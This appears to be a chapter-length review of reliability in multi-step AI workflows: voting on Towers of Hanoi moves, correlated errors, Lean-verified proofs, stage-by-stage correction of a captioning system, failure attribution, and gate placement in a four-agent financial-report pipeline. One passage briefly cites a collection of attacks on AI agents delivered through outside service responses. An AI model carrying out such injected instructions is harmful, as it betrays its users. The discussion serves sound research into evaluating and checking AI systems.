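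Because the strategy determines the correct answer for every position, Meyerson and colleagues could measure p on a random sample of moves before paying for the full run. Of the proprietary models they compared, o3-mini made the fewest errors and GPT-4.1 nano cost the least per token, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost for the whole task. They used it with k = 3, having calculated that this would give at least a 95% chance of a perfect run.

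### Voting on longer pieces

The same model could instead write m moves per answer and vote on the whole block. An answer is entirely right with probability pᵐ. Meyerson and colleagues assume that the most likely wrong answer has a single mistake, so its probability is (1 − p)pᵐ⁻¹. The right answer is still p/(1 − p) times as likely as this wrong one, so the vote remains just as reliable.

Voting on longer blocks takes far more computation, though, because most answers support neither candidate. The share that supports one of the two is pᵐ⁻¹, so the computation per move rises by a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹ for the same k. At 99% accuracy per move, that factor is 2.7 for a block of 100 moves and about 23,000 for a block of 1,000.

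This may partly explain why voting helped so little in the running-sum experiment. Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3 12B answer each turn without written reasoning, drew enough samples to match the token count of one reasoned answer, and took the majority answer. Voting improved results only marginally, much less than reasoning did. Each turn combined several operations, and models that didn't reason failed almost immediately when given two words per turn. The right total was therefore probably seldom the most common answer.

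Block length can't be the whole explanation, because voting also helped little with one word per turn. All the calls voting on a turn were given the same growing history, including any wrong totals in it, which could lead them all into the same mistake, whereas MAKER's calls get only the current position. Sinha and colleagues did not test the two explanations separately, but their result fits a general limit of voting, which removes only errors that vary from one sample to the next.

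### When the votes share a mistake

If a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting lowers accuracy. A model that is right 40% of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer will get a step right 23% of the time with k = 3 and less than 2% of the time with k = 10. In *DIANOIA* (2026), taking the majority of five answers lowered accuracy from 70.0% to 56.7% on problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, because the model was right less than half the time on many of them.

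Meyerson and colleagues' first evidence that errors were independent came from running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 moves. No move went wrong in both runs. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each run had only about ten errors. Independent errors would fall on the same move in only one in a hundred such experiments. But even if every move that failed the first time had a 10% chance of failing again, a hundred times the normal rate, about a third of such experiments would still show no repeated failures.

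The full run was a better test because it had a hundred times as many moves. Meyerson and colleagues counted the moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. Independent errors would have produced at most one or two such moves. When they allowed answers of up to 2,048 tokens, they found many more, especially when software repaired badly formatted answers to extract the intended move. They found fewer when they discarded those answers instead.

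Answers longer than about 700 tokens were right only around 90% of the time. They were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but their errors tended to fall on the same moves. In one example, the model wrongly decided that it could move a disk from underneath another one. It then found three legal moves instead of the one expected under the strategy, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the token limit. Repairing malformed output is common in AI workflows, but it can turn a visible sign of confusion into a normal-looking vote. Discarding 5% of answers instead adds only about 5% to the cost of the run.

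Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. At one error per thousand answers, a vote would practically never last that long, so this position must have been unusually hard for the model. In the two sample wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end. It mistook disk 14, at the bottom, for the top disk, and so moved disk 13 onto that peg. Both answers contain the same wrong move, but one puts disk 13 at the start of the list and the other at the end, so MAKER counted them as different candidates and split the votes for that move. Both resulting positions also have a larger disk on top of a smaller one. A few lines of code would have caught this, but MAKER's format check only looked for missing or duplicated disks.

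*LEAD* also tried voting on Checkers Jumping, a harder puzzle where such positions are common. The player swaps two rows of n pieces by sliding and jumping. With one call per move and a required lead of three votes, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13, which takes only 195 moves. Most moves had almost no errors, but on a few the model was wrong more than half the time, which more votes cannot fix. It typically lost count in a long row of identical pieces and returned a board that was one piece short. *LEAD*'s own method solved 76% of puzzles at n = 13. It has the model predict several moves ahead, so that it also reaches the difficult move from earlier, easier positions.

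Less extreme correlations between errors can also limit how much voting helps. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that, in its model of a committee whose members' errors are correlated, some error remains even with infinitely many members.

### What the method needs

MAKER needs a plan, which its prompt supplies. Meyerson and colleagues separate insight (coming up with a strategy) from execution (following it), and they tested only execution. MAKER also needs a task whose current state can be passed in full from one call to the next. In the puzzle, the disk positions and the previous move give the next call all the information it needs.

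*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) shows how strict this second requirement is. Over a million steps, losing necessary information in a handoff is as damaging as a wrong vote, so each can happen only about once in a million steps. Voting doesn't help if the handoff left out something every voter needed.

The answers must also be easy to compare, and the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one. In the pay workflow, copying the headcount from a table may meet all these requirements, because the question is fixed, the page contains the information and the answer is a single number. Writing the paragraph doesn't meet the requirement that answers be easy to compare, since two good paragraphs will almost never match.

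Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi to test whether a system of language models can carry out a very long series of steps. They agree that a short program solves the puzzle perfectly, but they chose it because its known answers make every error visible. One could also object that real tasks usually tolerate a few mistakes. They answer that some safety-critical tasks do not, and that aiming for zero errors exposes rare problems that a looser target would hide.

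Both replies are reasonable, but the first leaves the problem that ordinary code can often handle a task with a complete plan, a complete description of the current position and one correct answer per step. MAKER is most useful where a step also requires something code does badly, such as reading a scanned table, and still has a short answer. The Towers of Hanoi can't show how reliable voting is on steps like that.

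Meyerson and colleagues also expect safety benefits, though they did not test for them. Each call receives very little information, which makes it easier to restrict and audit, and small models can do most of the work. But a model given only one small step cannot detect when a series of harmless-looking steps adds up to something harmful.

### Attempts at more open tasks

In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues had the system find its own plan instead of giving it one. Models proposed ways to split a multiplication into simpler parts, other models voted on the proposals, and the process repeated until the parts were small enough to solve. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit by five-digit multiplication in the test and 95% of the six-digit ones. However, each problem still had a single correct number as its answer.

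Anchan and Sen did not require a complete handoff. Their agents reconciled a ledger, and after every five transactions a fresh agent took over from a written summary. They measured how much accuracy was lost through the summaries and how much a single agent lost as its context grew. From this they predicted that splitting the work would be more accurate than using a single agent beyond ten transactions. It was more accurate at all three lengths they tried, which were 20, 50 and 100 transactions. The experiment covered only one task and one model, and it did not include a vote on each step.

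Voting is harder when answers can't be compared exactly. In *DIANOIA*'s tests, voting among five samples improved results on MBPP, a set of programming problems, by only 2.0 percentage points, because correct programs can differ in their text. In *The Six Sigma Agent*, Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem for business documents by grouping answers with similar meanings and choosing the largest group. They calculate that five votes reduce a 5% error rate to about 0.1%, and they report that their system is 14,700 times as reliable as a single agent.

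That number deserves scepticism. It is the authors' assumed 5% error rate divided by their target of 3.4 errors per million, and confirming a rate that low would take millions of actions with known answers. Their calculation treats errors as independent because each call uses a different random seed, but changing the seed does not remove a mistake that the model makes most of the time. The authors also work for Lyzr, which sells AI agents. Grouping by meaning is also risky, because two sentences that differ only in a headcount can look very similar.

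*Reasoning Consensus* (2026) compares the reasoning steps of several attempts and looks for the line of argument with the most support. In some of its examples, popular steps were wrong. In a medical question, six attempts wrongly identified a birth defect as an omphalocele. The combined argument included that step but still reached the correct diagnosis, gastroschisis. In a tax question, eight of twelve attempts gave the wrong answer, and the method chose it too.

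For long written answers, *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) replaces vote counting with a model that reads all the candidates and merges them. The model is told that one candidate covering an important point well can outweigh many that leave it out. This is a sensible way to write a report, but MAKER's formula no longer applies, and the result depends on the merging model's judgement. Similarly, the mathematical theory in *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) covers structures like MAKER's but not debates in prose, where messages can be persuasive and confidently wrong.

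### Proofs that a program checks

In mathematics, a program can check every step without a vote. Lean, a proof assistant, reads proofs written in a formal language, and its core accepts a step only if that step follows from the definitions and earlier results by fixed rules of logic. Unless the core has a bug, it catches every invalid step, so an accepted proof is valid however many steps it has. The proof author's error rate then affects only how long it takes to find a proof that Lean accepts, even if the errors are correlated.

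A result from November 2026 shows how much trust this can create. A polytope is a shape with flat faces in any number of dimensions. The Hirsch conjecture held that one can get from any corner of a polytope to any other by following at most n − d edges, where n is the number of faces of the highest dimension and d is the number of dimensions. Francisco Santos disproved it in 2010. *A Formal Disproof of the Hirsch Conjecture* (2023) used a proof assistant to check two counterexamples, the larger of which has 23 dimensions and 73,224 corners.

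The polynomial Hirsch conjecture made a weaker claim, that some polynomial in n and d limits the number of edges. OpenAI released a disproof on 24 November, according to Kalai (2026) in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts accepted it without looking at the proof because it came with a Lean certificate. Nobody could check this counterexample by listing its corners. The smallest polytope in the construction has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a figure Huiberts got from an AI.

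Lean can't check whether the formal statement says what people meant. If someone had mistakenly written n − d in place of "some polynomial", Lean would have accepted a correct proof of something mathematicians had known since 2010. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) likewise points out that people still have to check the formal statement of an earlier OpenAI result, a disproof of a conjecture about how quickly computers can solve certain problems.

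Anyone relying on a formal proof also has to check which claims it covers. In December 2026, OpenAI released six papers on four-dimensional spheres. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) points out that Lean had accepted one counterexample to a famous conjecture, while the papers make broader claims, including that there are infinitely many such counterexamples. Other papers have no formal proof. *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of the company's mathematical results, quotes OpenAI's warning that some of these "could have issues".

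Errors can also arise when a conjecture is translated into a problem that a computer can solve. Mathematicians had translated Keller's conjecture, which is about filling space with cubes, into a question about networks and then into a logical formula that software could settle. A mistake in either translation would have made the software's correct answer irrelevant to the conjecture. *An End-To-End Verification of Keller's Conjecture* (Gallicchio, Codel and colleagues, 2026) therefore also verifies the translations and the symmetry arguments that shortened the search.

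Definitions can be checked the same way. In July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when functions built from polynomials can be reversed, and credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to it. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checks the calculation in Isabelle, another proof assistant, and also proves that the quantities in its formal version are the ones the conjecture refers to.

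## An image-captioning system: do better parts make a better whole?

Most stages of an AI workflow produce output that varies in quality, rather than being simply right or wrong like a step in a Lean proof. A later stage may also partly depend on the flaws of an earlier one, so only an experiment can show whether improving a stage improves the final result. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) reports an early experiment of this kind on a system that writes captions for photographs.

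The system dates from 2015 and has three stages. A word detector with a 1,000-word vocabulary lists words that seem to fit the image and gives each a confidence score. A sentence generator, which has no access to the image, turns the words into the 500 most likely captions. A ranker compares those captions with the image and picks the best match. The developers trained each stage separately.

### Correcting one stage at a time

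Paid online workers rated the system's captions for 1,000 photographs on a scale from 1 to 5. A caption counted as satisfactory if most of its raters gave it a 4 or 5. Workers then corrected the output of one stage, the software ran the remaining stages on the corrected version, and raters scored the new caption.

Workers corrected each stage differently. For the detector, they added missing words and removed wrong ones. For the generator, they removed captions that were badly written or made no sense, such as one about a cat playing a video game. For the ranker, they looked at the image and voted on the ranker's top ten captions.

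| Stage corrected | Satisfactory captions | Maximum cost of the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Word detector | 68.0% | $450 |
| Sentence generator | 59.3% | $900 |
| Ranker | 73.6% | $250 |
| All three | 86.9% | $1,600 |

Rating the final captions cost another $250, so the most expensive experiment cost up to $1,850, or less than two dollars per image. Correcting the ranker added 15.8 percentage points, compared with 10.2 for the detector, and cost less. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most.

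This does not mean that the ranker made the most mistakes, because it comes last, and a person who does its job can avoid errors from both earlier stages, for instance by passing over captions that mention an object missing from the photograph. Workers could delete the generator's bad captions but not write better ones, so the small gain of 1.5 points is weak evidence of what a more capable generator would achieve. Nushi and colleagues recommend combining any improvement to the detector with a better generator. All the corrections also simulate near-perfect stages, which developers may be unable to build.

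Even a perfect ranker would have left many bad captions, because for 19.2% of the images, most workers found no good caption among the ten candidates. Reranking alone could therefore give good captions for at most about 80.8% of the images. Correcting all three stages got past that limit because better words led to better candidates. The remaining failures had causes that none of these corrections could remove. One photograph showed a guitar, but the detector's vocabulary didn't include that word. In another, the detector correctly listed "horse", but the scene was so unusual that the generator produced no sentence describing it.

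### Entangled stages and non-monotonic errors

The system captioned one photograph "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though there was no blender in it. The detector listed the word "blender" with a low confidence score of 0.57. The generator built an odd sentence around the word and ranked it only 108th out of 500. The ranker then chose that sentence despite the low score. Any of the three stages could have prevented the mistake, so it can't be attributed to just one of them. Nushi and colleagues call this entanglement.

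*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) contrasts the captioning system with a program that calculates taxes. One part calculates income, a second calculates deductions, and a third writes the tax return. If the deductions are wrong, a programmer can check whether the second part calculated them correctly from the income figure it received. If it did, the fault lies in the first part. This works because the tax rules determine the right output for every input, whereas no rule determines the right list of words for a photograph or how far the ranker should make up for a doubtful list.

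A second photograph showed a keyboard and a teddy bear wearing glasses. The detector wrongly listed "computer", and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When workers removed "computer" and the remaining words got full confidence scores, the caption got worse, describing a person with glasses holding the teddy bear. The generator had learned from ordinary captions, in which people, not teddy bears, wear glasses, so it probably added a person to make the sentence more likely. Nushi and colleagues call these non-monotonic errors, because improving a part does not always improve the whole.

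The same thing may happen in a tax program if two bugs cancel out and a programmer fixes only one. The tax rules make it possible to find the other bug, whereas a later learned stage may be doing exactly what its training rewarded.

Correcting only the activities (the verbs) in the word lists lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference of seven captions in 1,000 that could be chance. The other ratings are stronger evidence that this correction made the captions worse. The captions' accuracy hardly changed, but raters found their language worse because the generator built phrases like "a woman holding an office" around the corrected verbs. Correcting only the objects gave 69.1% satisfactory captions, slightly more than correcting both objects and activities.

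On average, though, the effects of correcting the three stages combined predictably. Correcting the detector multiplied the share of satisfactory captions by 1.18, correcting the generator by 1.03 and correcting the ranker by 1.27. If these effects were independent, 88.8% of captions would be satisfactory after correcting all three, close to the measured 86.9%. Adding the three gains instead would give 85.3%. Entanglement therefore hardly affects a forecast for 1,000 images, but it matters a great deal when diagnosing why one caption is wrong.

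The method requires that stages have clearly separate inputs and outputs, that people can read and correct those outputs, and that no stage feeds back into an earlier one. Many of today's workflows meet the first two requirements better than the captioning system did because their stages exchange ordinary text, but agents that return to earlier steps do not meet the third.

### Scoring a retrieval system by stage

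Correcting stages by hand is slow, so most teams give each stage its own score. A common example is a retrieval system, which looks up documents and has a language model answer from them. Microsoft's *Hierarchical Waterfall Evaluation of Query Classification, Retrieval & Generation* (2025) describes how engineers scored such a system for a large company. In that system, a router sends each question to one or more specialised agents, which search for documents, pick out passages and write an answer.

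Suppose an employee asks how many weeks of parental leave the company offers. Each score can miss an error in the answer:

| Score | What it measures | An error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | Whether the question reaches the agents an expert would choose | The personnel agent searches an outdated collection |
| Retrieval | How many of the retrieved passages are relevant, and how many of the relevant ones the search found | The model reads the wrong row of the right table |
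| Groundedness | Whether the retrieved passages support the answer | The passages come from last year's policy |
| Final answer | How closely the answer matches an expert's | The expert was wrong, or the two texts differ in just one number |

Good work can also score badly. Microsoft's engineers found that web addresses change and that another page may be just as good, so for web searches they stopped requiring an exact match and compared passages and answers instead. They also worried that a single expert's reference answers could be biased, and proposed having several experts review each answer. Groundedness checks often split an answer into separate claims, which causes further problems in long texts.

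The engineers scored retrieval and answers only for questions that the router had handled correctly, so routing errors did not lower the retrieval score. But the scores depend on one another, which makes them easy to misread. If the router is right 85% of the time and 80% of correctly routed questions get a correct answer, then about 68% of all questions are answered correctly, assuming that misrouted ones always fail. Multiplying by the retrieval score as well would count failed searches twice, because they have already lowered the answer score.

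A better router can even make an unchanged search look worse. Suppose the router routes 80 of 100 questions correctly, and the search finds the right passage for 72 of them, or 90%. The improved router gets 90 right, but the ten additional questions are harder, and the search succeeds on only five of them. The search's score falls to 86%, although the system now finds the right passage for 77 questions instead of 72. Microsoft's team raised routing accuracy from the 70s to the high 80s by studying which kinds of question went wrong, so this effect could easily arise in practice.

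Good scores for the steps also do not guarantee a correct result. Gritta, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems*, wrote checklists of the steps a research agent should take. One task asked for the points scored by all Formula 1 drivers over 28 in a certain race. An agent using GPT-4.1-mini failed to identify the right drivers and so gave the wrong answer, but it still scored 97 out of 100 on the checklist. An agent using GPT-4.1 gave the right answer but scored 84, losing points for adding up the numbers without a code tool.

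Gritta and colleagues think the two scores measure different qualities, and argue that in medicine or law a correct answer reached by skipping steps is still a risk. That is a good reason to check the process for its own sake, but it does not make the checklist a good predictor of whether the answer is correct. On 15 questions from the GAIA benchmark, an agent using o3-mini averaged 44 on the checklist and answered six questions correctly, while one using GPT-4.1-mini averaged 70 and answered five correctly.

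Using stage scores to predict whether a whole workflow will fail is hard even in school mathematics. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a checker for each stage of workflows that solved short problems, and the checkers were right about 88% of the time on average. The researchers then tried several ways to combine the checkers' scores, such as taking the lowest or the average, or giving more weight to stages near the start or the end. No single method predicted failure best on all four sets of problems.

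The 88% may also be too high. In the largest set, three crowd workers judged each stage, and their agreement was only 0.41 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Sung and colleagues kept the 973 of 1,975 stages on which all three agreed, which were probably the easier ones to judge.

### Valid format, damaged evidence

The easiest check on a component is whether its output has the right format for the next program to read. *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation* (Rahman, 2026) tested what happens to this check when the evidence passed between stages gets worse. The study took 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies and prepared each in four versions: one clean, one compressed so that details disappeared, one missing required parts, and one containing conflicting information. In three stages, the model GLM-5.2 made a decision on each version,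 audited that decision, and handled problems.

The share of decisions with a valid format rose from 51% with clean evidence to 85% with compressed evidence. It also rose at the other two stages and for the other kinds of damage, though the increases for missing parts were small enough that they could be due to chance. But the share of outputs that counted as successful fell to zero at every stage, from between 42% and 52%.

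As a gate for damaged evidence, the format check would be worse than useless. At the decision stage it flagged 15% of the cases with compressed evidence and 49% of the clean ones, so an output that passed was more likely to rest on damaged evidence than one that failed. Rahman does not establish why, but suggests that a model with less information to express may find it easier to fill in the required fields. The result also depends on an unusually poor baseline, since a model that got the format right 99% of the time on clean evidence would have almost no room to improve.

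The audit stage did much better, reporting the damage in all 141 of its validly formatted outputs on damaged cases. But the third stage repaired none of the 112 such cases in which its own output was valid. A warning helps only if a later stage can act on it, for example by fetching the missing document, and Rahman did not test such a stage.

The fall to zero and the perfect audit may largely reflect the same fact, that GLM-5.2 noticed the damage. An output counted as successful if its format was valid and the model itself had given a positive verdict in one of the fields. Every validly formatted output contained that verdict on clean evidence, and none did on damaged evidence. A stage that correctly reports insufficient evidence would therefore count as a failure here, even though that report may be exactly what the next stage needs. The result about format is the firmest from this experiment,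 which covered one model and one run and had no independent human judgment of the outputs.

### Naming the stage that failed

When a run fails, developers usually read the log to find out which stage to repair. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected 184 logs of failed runs from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the logs, or 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best AI methods identified the agent that made the decisive error 53.5% of the time and the step where it occurred 14.2% of the time.

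Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested two versions of GPT-5.6 and three Claude models (Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) on the same collection. On short logs, averaging nine steps, the models named the right agent 57% to 67% of the time and the right step 43% to 52% of the time. On long logs, averaging 29 steps, the ranges were 57% to 82% for the agent and 25% to 39% for the step. The percentages suggest there were only 28 long logs, so the models' ranking on them means little. Zheng and colleagues did not test GPT-6 or the Claude Fable models.

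Zheng and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of each of seven small open models. The classifier often located the faulty step when the model's own answer did not. For Qwen 7B on short logs, the classifier was right 48% of the time, while the best of three prompting methods reached 14%. They conclude that models contain more information about failures than their answers show. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since only the classifier had learned from labelled examples.

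Logs often leave out information needed to find the step that caused a failure. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, recorded the full input of every stage in 220 failed runs. With complete logs, their standard method found the faulty step 30% of the time. Without the inputs, accuracy fell to 19%, because a bad output may be a reasonable response to a bad input. Letting the method rerun the system from suspected steps raised accuracy only to 33%.

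Identifying the stage responsible for a failure is difficult partly because there is more than one sensible definition of fault. Suppose one agent invents a fact, and two steps later a second agent, whose job is to catch such inventions, misses it. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting its mistake would have made the run succeed. Chen and colleagues would blame the second, because the system could still have recovered until then. A developer would therefore work on a different stage depending on which definition they used.

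*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) asked three experts to mark every step that they thought had caused a failure, and their answers differed in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another accepts that it starts by writing code. The paper argues that low accuracy scores partly reflect benchmarks that allow only one right answer. Models also disagree. *ReCast* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 name the faulty step in 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs and two agreed on 346, while the other 384 went to people for review.

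A majority among models that read the same log is weak evidence because the models may share the same mistake. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises developers to first rule out a broken test or a missing permission, either of which can make correct work look wrong. If the evidence still fits several causes, it recommends recording the cause as unresolved.

### Testing a component check

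Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can never separate a cause of a failure from something that merely occurs alongside it. In one collection of attacks on AI agents, 85% of the successful ones arrived through the responses of outside services, but 85% of the tasks they could classify delivered the attack that way. The success figure therefore doesn't show whether agents trust such responses too much. The remedy is to save a run partway, change one thing, and let the run continue.

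Nushi and colleagues did this with captions, and Sinha and colleagues did it when they planted wrong totals in the running sum. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a recent programming benchmark, ChainSWE, in which agents fix a series of bugs in the same code. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the code was in a correct state before each new bug, but 36.5% when they had to continue from earlier work. The difference measures how much damage passed from one task to the next.

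The same approach can test a component check. In the pay workflow, a team would find finished runs in which the extract stage copied the wrong headcount. It would correct the number, rerun the calculate, write and review stages, and ask someone to judge the original and new paragraphs without knowing which is which. It would also plant wrong headcounts in good runs.

Suppose the team plants 100 errors at the extract stage, and 50 of them make the final paragraph wrong. The fraction of errors that reach the final output, which is m in the formula for errors that wash out, is then 0.5. Suppose also that a check on this stage flags 80 of the 100 errors, including all 50 harmless ones. The check catches 80% of all the errors, but only 30 of the 50 that make the paragraph wrong, or 60%.

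Some paragraphs will change because models vary from run to run, so the team also needs to rerun the later stages with nothing altered. If 8 of 100 correct paragraphs turn out wrong in that rerun, a planted error counts as having an effect only if it spoils clearly more than 8. The saved state must also be complete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulation whose tools failed at random. When the tools failed 5% of the time, 9 of the restored runs differed from the original, and when they failed 20% of the time, 20 did. The saved files had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers. Restored copies of the same state all agreed with one another, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

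Many teams could not run such a test on published systems because the records do not exist. In *ReproEvalCard*, Pattnayak and Bhatia (2026) examined 55 papers on multi-stage workflows and found that 61% provided no intermediate outputs. They tried to reconstruct 20 of the evaluations from the papers alone and succeeded with 2.

Testing each stage by itself can also miss a correction that helps only in combination with another. Correct verbs did not improve the captions while the generator turned them into nonsense, but they might have helped with a better generator. Five stages allow 31 combinations of corrections, so a team with a limited budget could start by correcting each stage alone and then each of the four pairs of adjacent stages.

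## A four-agent financial report: where checks should be placed

Planting errors in a workflow can also show where a check is most useful. Singh and Pawar did this in *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) with four AI agents that write financial reports. A researcher copies exact figures from company filings, an analyst calculates growth rates and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer edits the result. Each agent after the researcher sees only the text from the agent before it, so the reviewer can check the report for internal consistency but can't compare it with the filings.

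Singh and Pawar took 140 questions from FinanceBench, a set of expert-annotated questions about real filings. They planted 346 false numbers, two or three per question, immediately after the researcher agent's stage. Software created them by changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 percentage points.

The paper uses Boeing to illustrate the problem. The company's cost of goods sold is $63.1 billion, but the researcher writes $71.2 billion. The analyst then calculates an increase of 8.3% on the previous year. The writer reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions, and the reviewer approves the analysis as well structured. On these numbers, the previous year's costs were about $65.7 billion, so costs actually fell by about 4%. Correcting only the $71.2 billion figure would leave the wrong growth rate and the explanation for it in the report.

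### How errors become harder to find

Singh and Pawar checked the output of every stage in two ways. A GPT-4o judge looked for suspicious claims without any sources. A number matcher, which is ordinary software, compared each figure with FinanceBench's answers and evidence, and with the researcher's text from before the planting. The table shows the share of the 346 errors that each one flagged:

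| Output checked | GPT-4o judge | Number matcher | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

The largest drop comes when the analyst turns raw figures into calculations. The reviewer makes almost no difference, and the matcher does slightly better on the reviewed text than on the writer's draft. Both methods missed the same 82 errors, 23.7% of those in the final reports.

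Singh and Pawar conclude that the pipeline hides errors that were visible at the start. This is probably part of the explanation, but some false numbers also never reach the final report. In separate runs with another model and no checks, only 60.7% of the planted numbers were still in the final report. No check can flag a number that the writer left out, so some of the 82 undetected errors may have been absent from the report rather than hidden in it.

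### Gates compared with a check at the end

The placement experiment tested three versions of the workflow, using Gemini 2.5 Flash for all four agents. One had no checks, one had a number matcher after the reviewer, and one had the same kind of matcher as a gate at each of the three handoffs. When a gate found a wrong number, it added an instruction for the next agent to use the correct one.

| | No check | Check at the end | Gates at every handoff |
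|---|---|---|---|
| Planted numbers that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted numbers | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Rated quality (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates could get errors corrected, but the check at the end could only report them, because no agent came after it. Since that check never changed the text, the 2.3-point difference between the first two columns is just variation between runs. Singh and Pawar present the comparison as a test of timing alone, with identical tools used at different moments, but it mainly shows that correcting errors works better than leaving them alone. It does not show how much of the 42-point difference between late and early checks comes from placement.

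A fairer test would pass the end check's findings to a fifth agent that corrects the report. In the first experiment, the number matcher still flagged 67.1% of the errors in the finished text, so a late correction might remove many of them. The conclusions that other agents had drawn from those numbers, such as Boeing's cost headwinds, would be harder to fix. This is a good argument for correcting early, but the experiment didn't measure it. The survival figures, including the 16.2%, count only the planted numbers, so they may miss false growth rates that remained in the reports.

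The gates also left gaps in the reports. For 87 of the 266 errors they flagged (32.7%), the next agents dropped the false number without putting in the correct one. Singh and Pawar blame these gaps for the lower quality rating, which was 3.93 with the gates and 4.44 with the end check, a drop of 0.51. Yet the end check could not have improved the reports, so its 0.28-point lead over the unchecked version must also be variation between runs. Compared with the unchecked version, the gates lowered the rating by only 0.23. The rating also measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report with a false number could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

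### Gates that miss the same errors

Singh and Pawar turn their results into a model for planning where to put gates. The gate after the researcher flagged 75.4% of the 346 errors, the one after the analyst 51.7%, and the one after the writer 10.7%. The shares that escaped were therefore 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying them gives the predicted share that slips past every gate:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 ≈ 10.6%

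The gates together flagged 76.9% of the errors, so 23.1% passed all of them, more than twice the prediction. The paper instead compares the prediction with the 16.2% of errors that survived, and attributes the difference to numbers that agents had reformatted or rounded. Survival is the wrong measure here, because an error can pass every gate and still disappear when the writer leaves it out.

The gate after the researcher missed 85 of the 346 errors. If the gates' misses had been independent, the two later gates would have caught about 48 of these, but they caught 5. Nearly everything else they flagged was an error the first gate had already found. All three gates used the same kind of matcher with the same tolerance, so a number written in a form that one gate couldn't match would often get past the next one too.

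Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how such overlap affects a series of gates. The formula for two correlated steps applies here too. If each gate misses 30% of errors on average and their misses have a correlation of 0.3, 15.3% of errors get past both gates, compared with 9% if the gates were independent. The gap widens with every gate, because the errors that reach a late gate have already got past the earlier ones. In Han's example, half of all answers are wrong at the start and the gates never reject a correct one. After five gates, the independence formula predicts that 0.2% of the accepted answers are wrong, while the true figure is 4.7%.

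Adding more gates of the same kind won't remove errors that this kind of gate can never catch. Singh and Pawar's results come close to the extreme where extra gates catch nothing new, since three gates missed nearly as many errors as one. Han proposes making the gates differ, for example by using another model family or another source of evidence.

Overlap also appears when one checker judges several answers to the same question. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) studied this in GRPO, a training method that samples a group of answers to each question and scores them. In groups of eight, the checker's errors had a correlation of 0.53, so eight verdicts carried only as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). The correlation was close to zero for answers that needed only simple reformatting, but reached 0.69 for some types of answer whose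 structure the checker had to interpret.

### What the escape rates can't show

The escape rates, which rise from 24.6% to 89.3%, are shares of all 346 errors, including those that had already left the text. They therefore understate how well the later gates caught the errors that reached them. Only 70.2% of the planted numbers were still there at the gate after the analyst, and 24.6% at the gate after the writer. Of the numbers still present, the three gates flagged roughly 78%, 74% and 43%, so the gate after the analyst did almost as well as the one before it. The last gate did worse, but it flagged only 10.7% of all errors largely because few were left. In the first experiment, which had no gates, the matcher flagged 65.0% at the same point.

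Singh and Pawar also say that the gate after the researcher is worth more than the other two combined. It found most of the errors, but at least 158 of the 261 numbers it flagged were still in the analyst's text, perhaps because the analyst did not act on the notes or quoted the false number beside the correct one. The gate after the analyst flagged many of these again, and the number of planted errors in the text then fell from 243 to 85. Repeating the warning may have mattered a great deal, even though the second gate found almost nothing new. A run with only the first gate would settle this, but Singh and Pawar report none.

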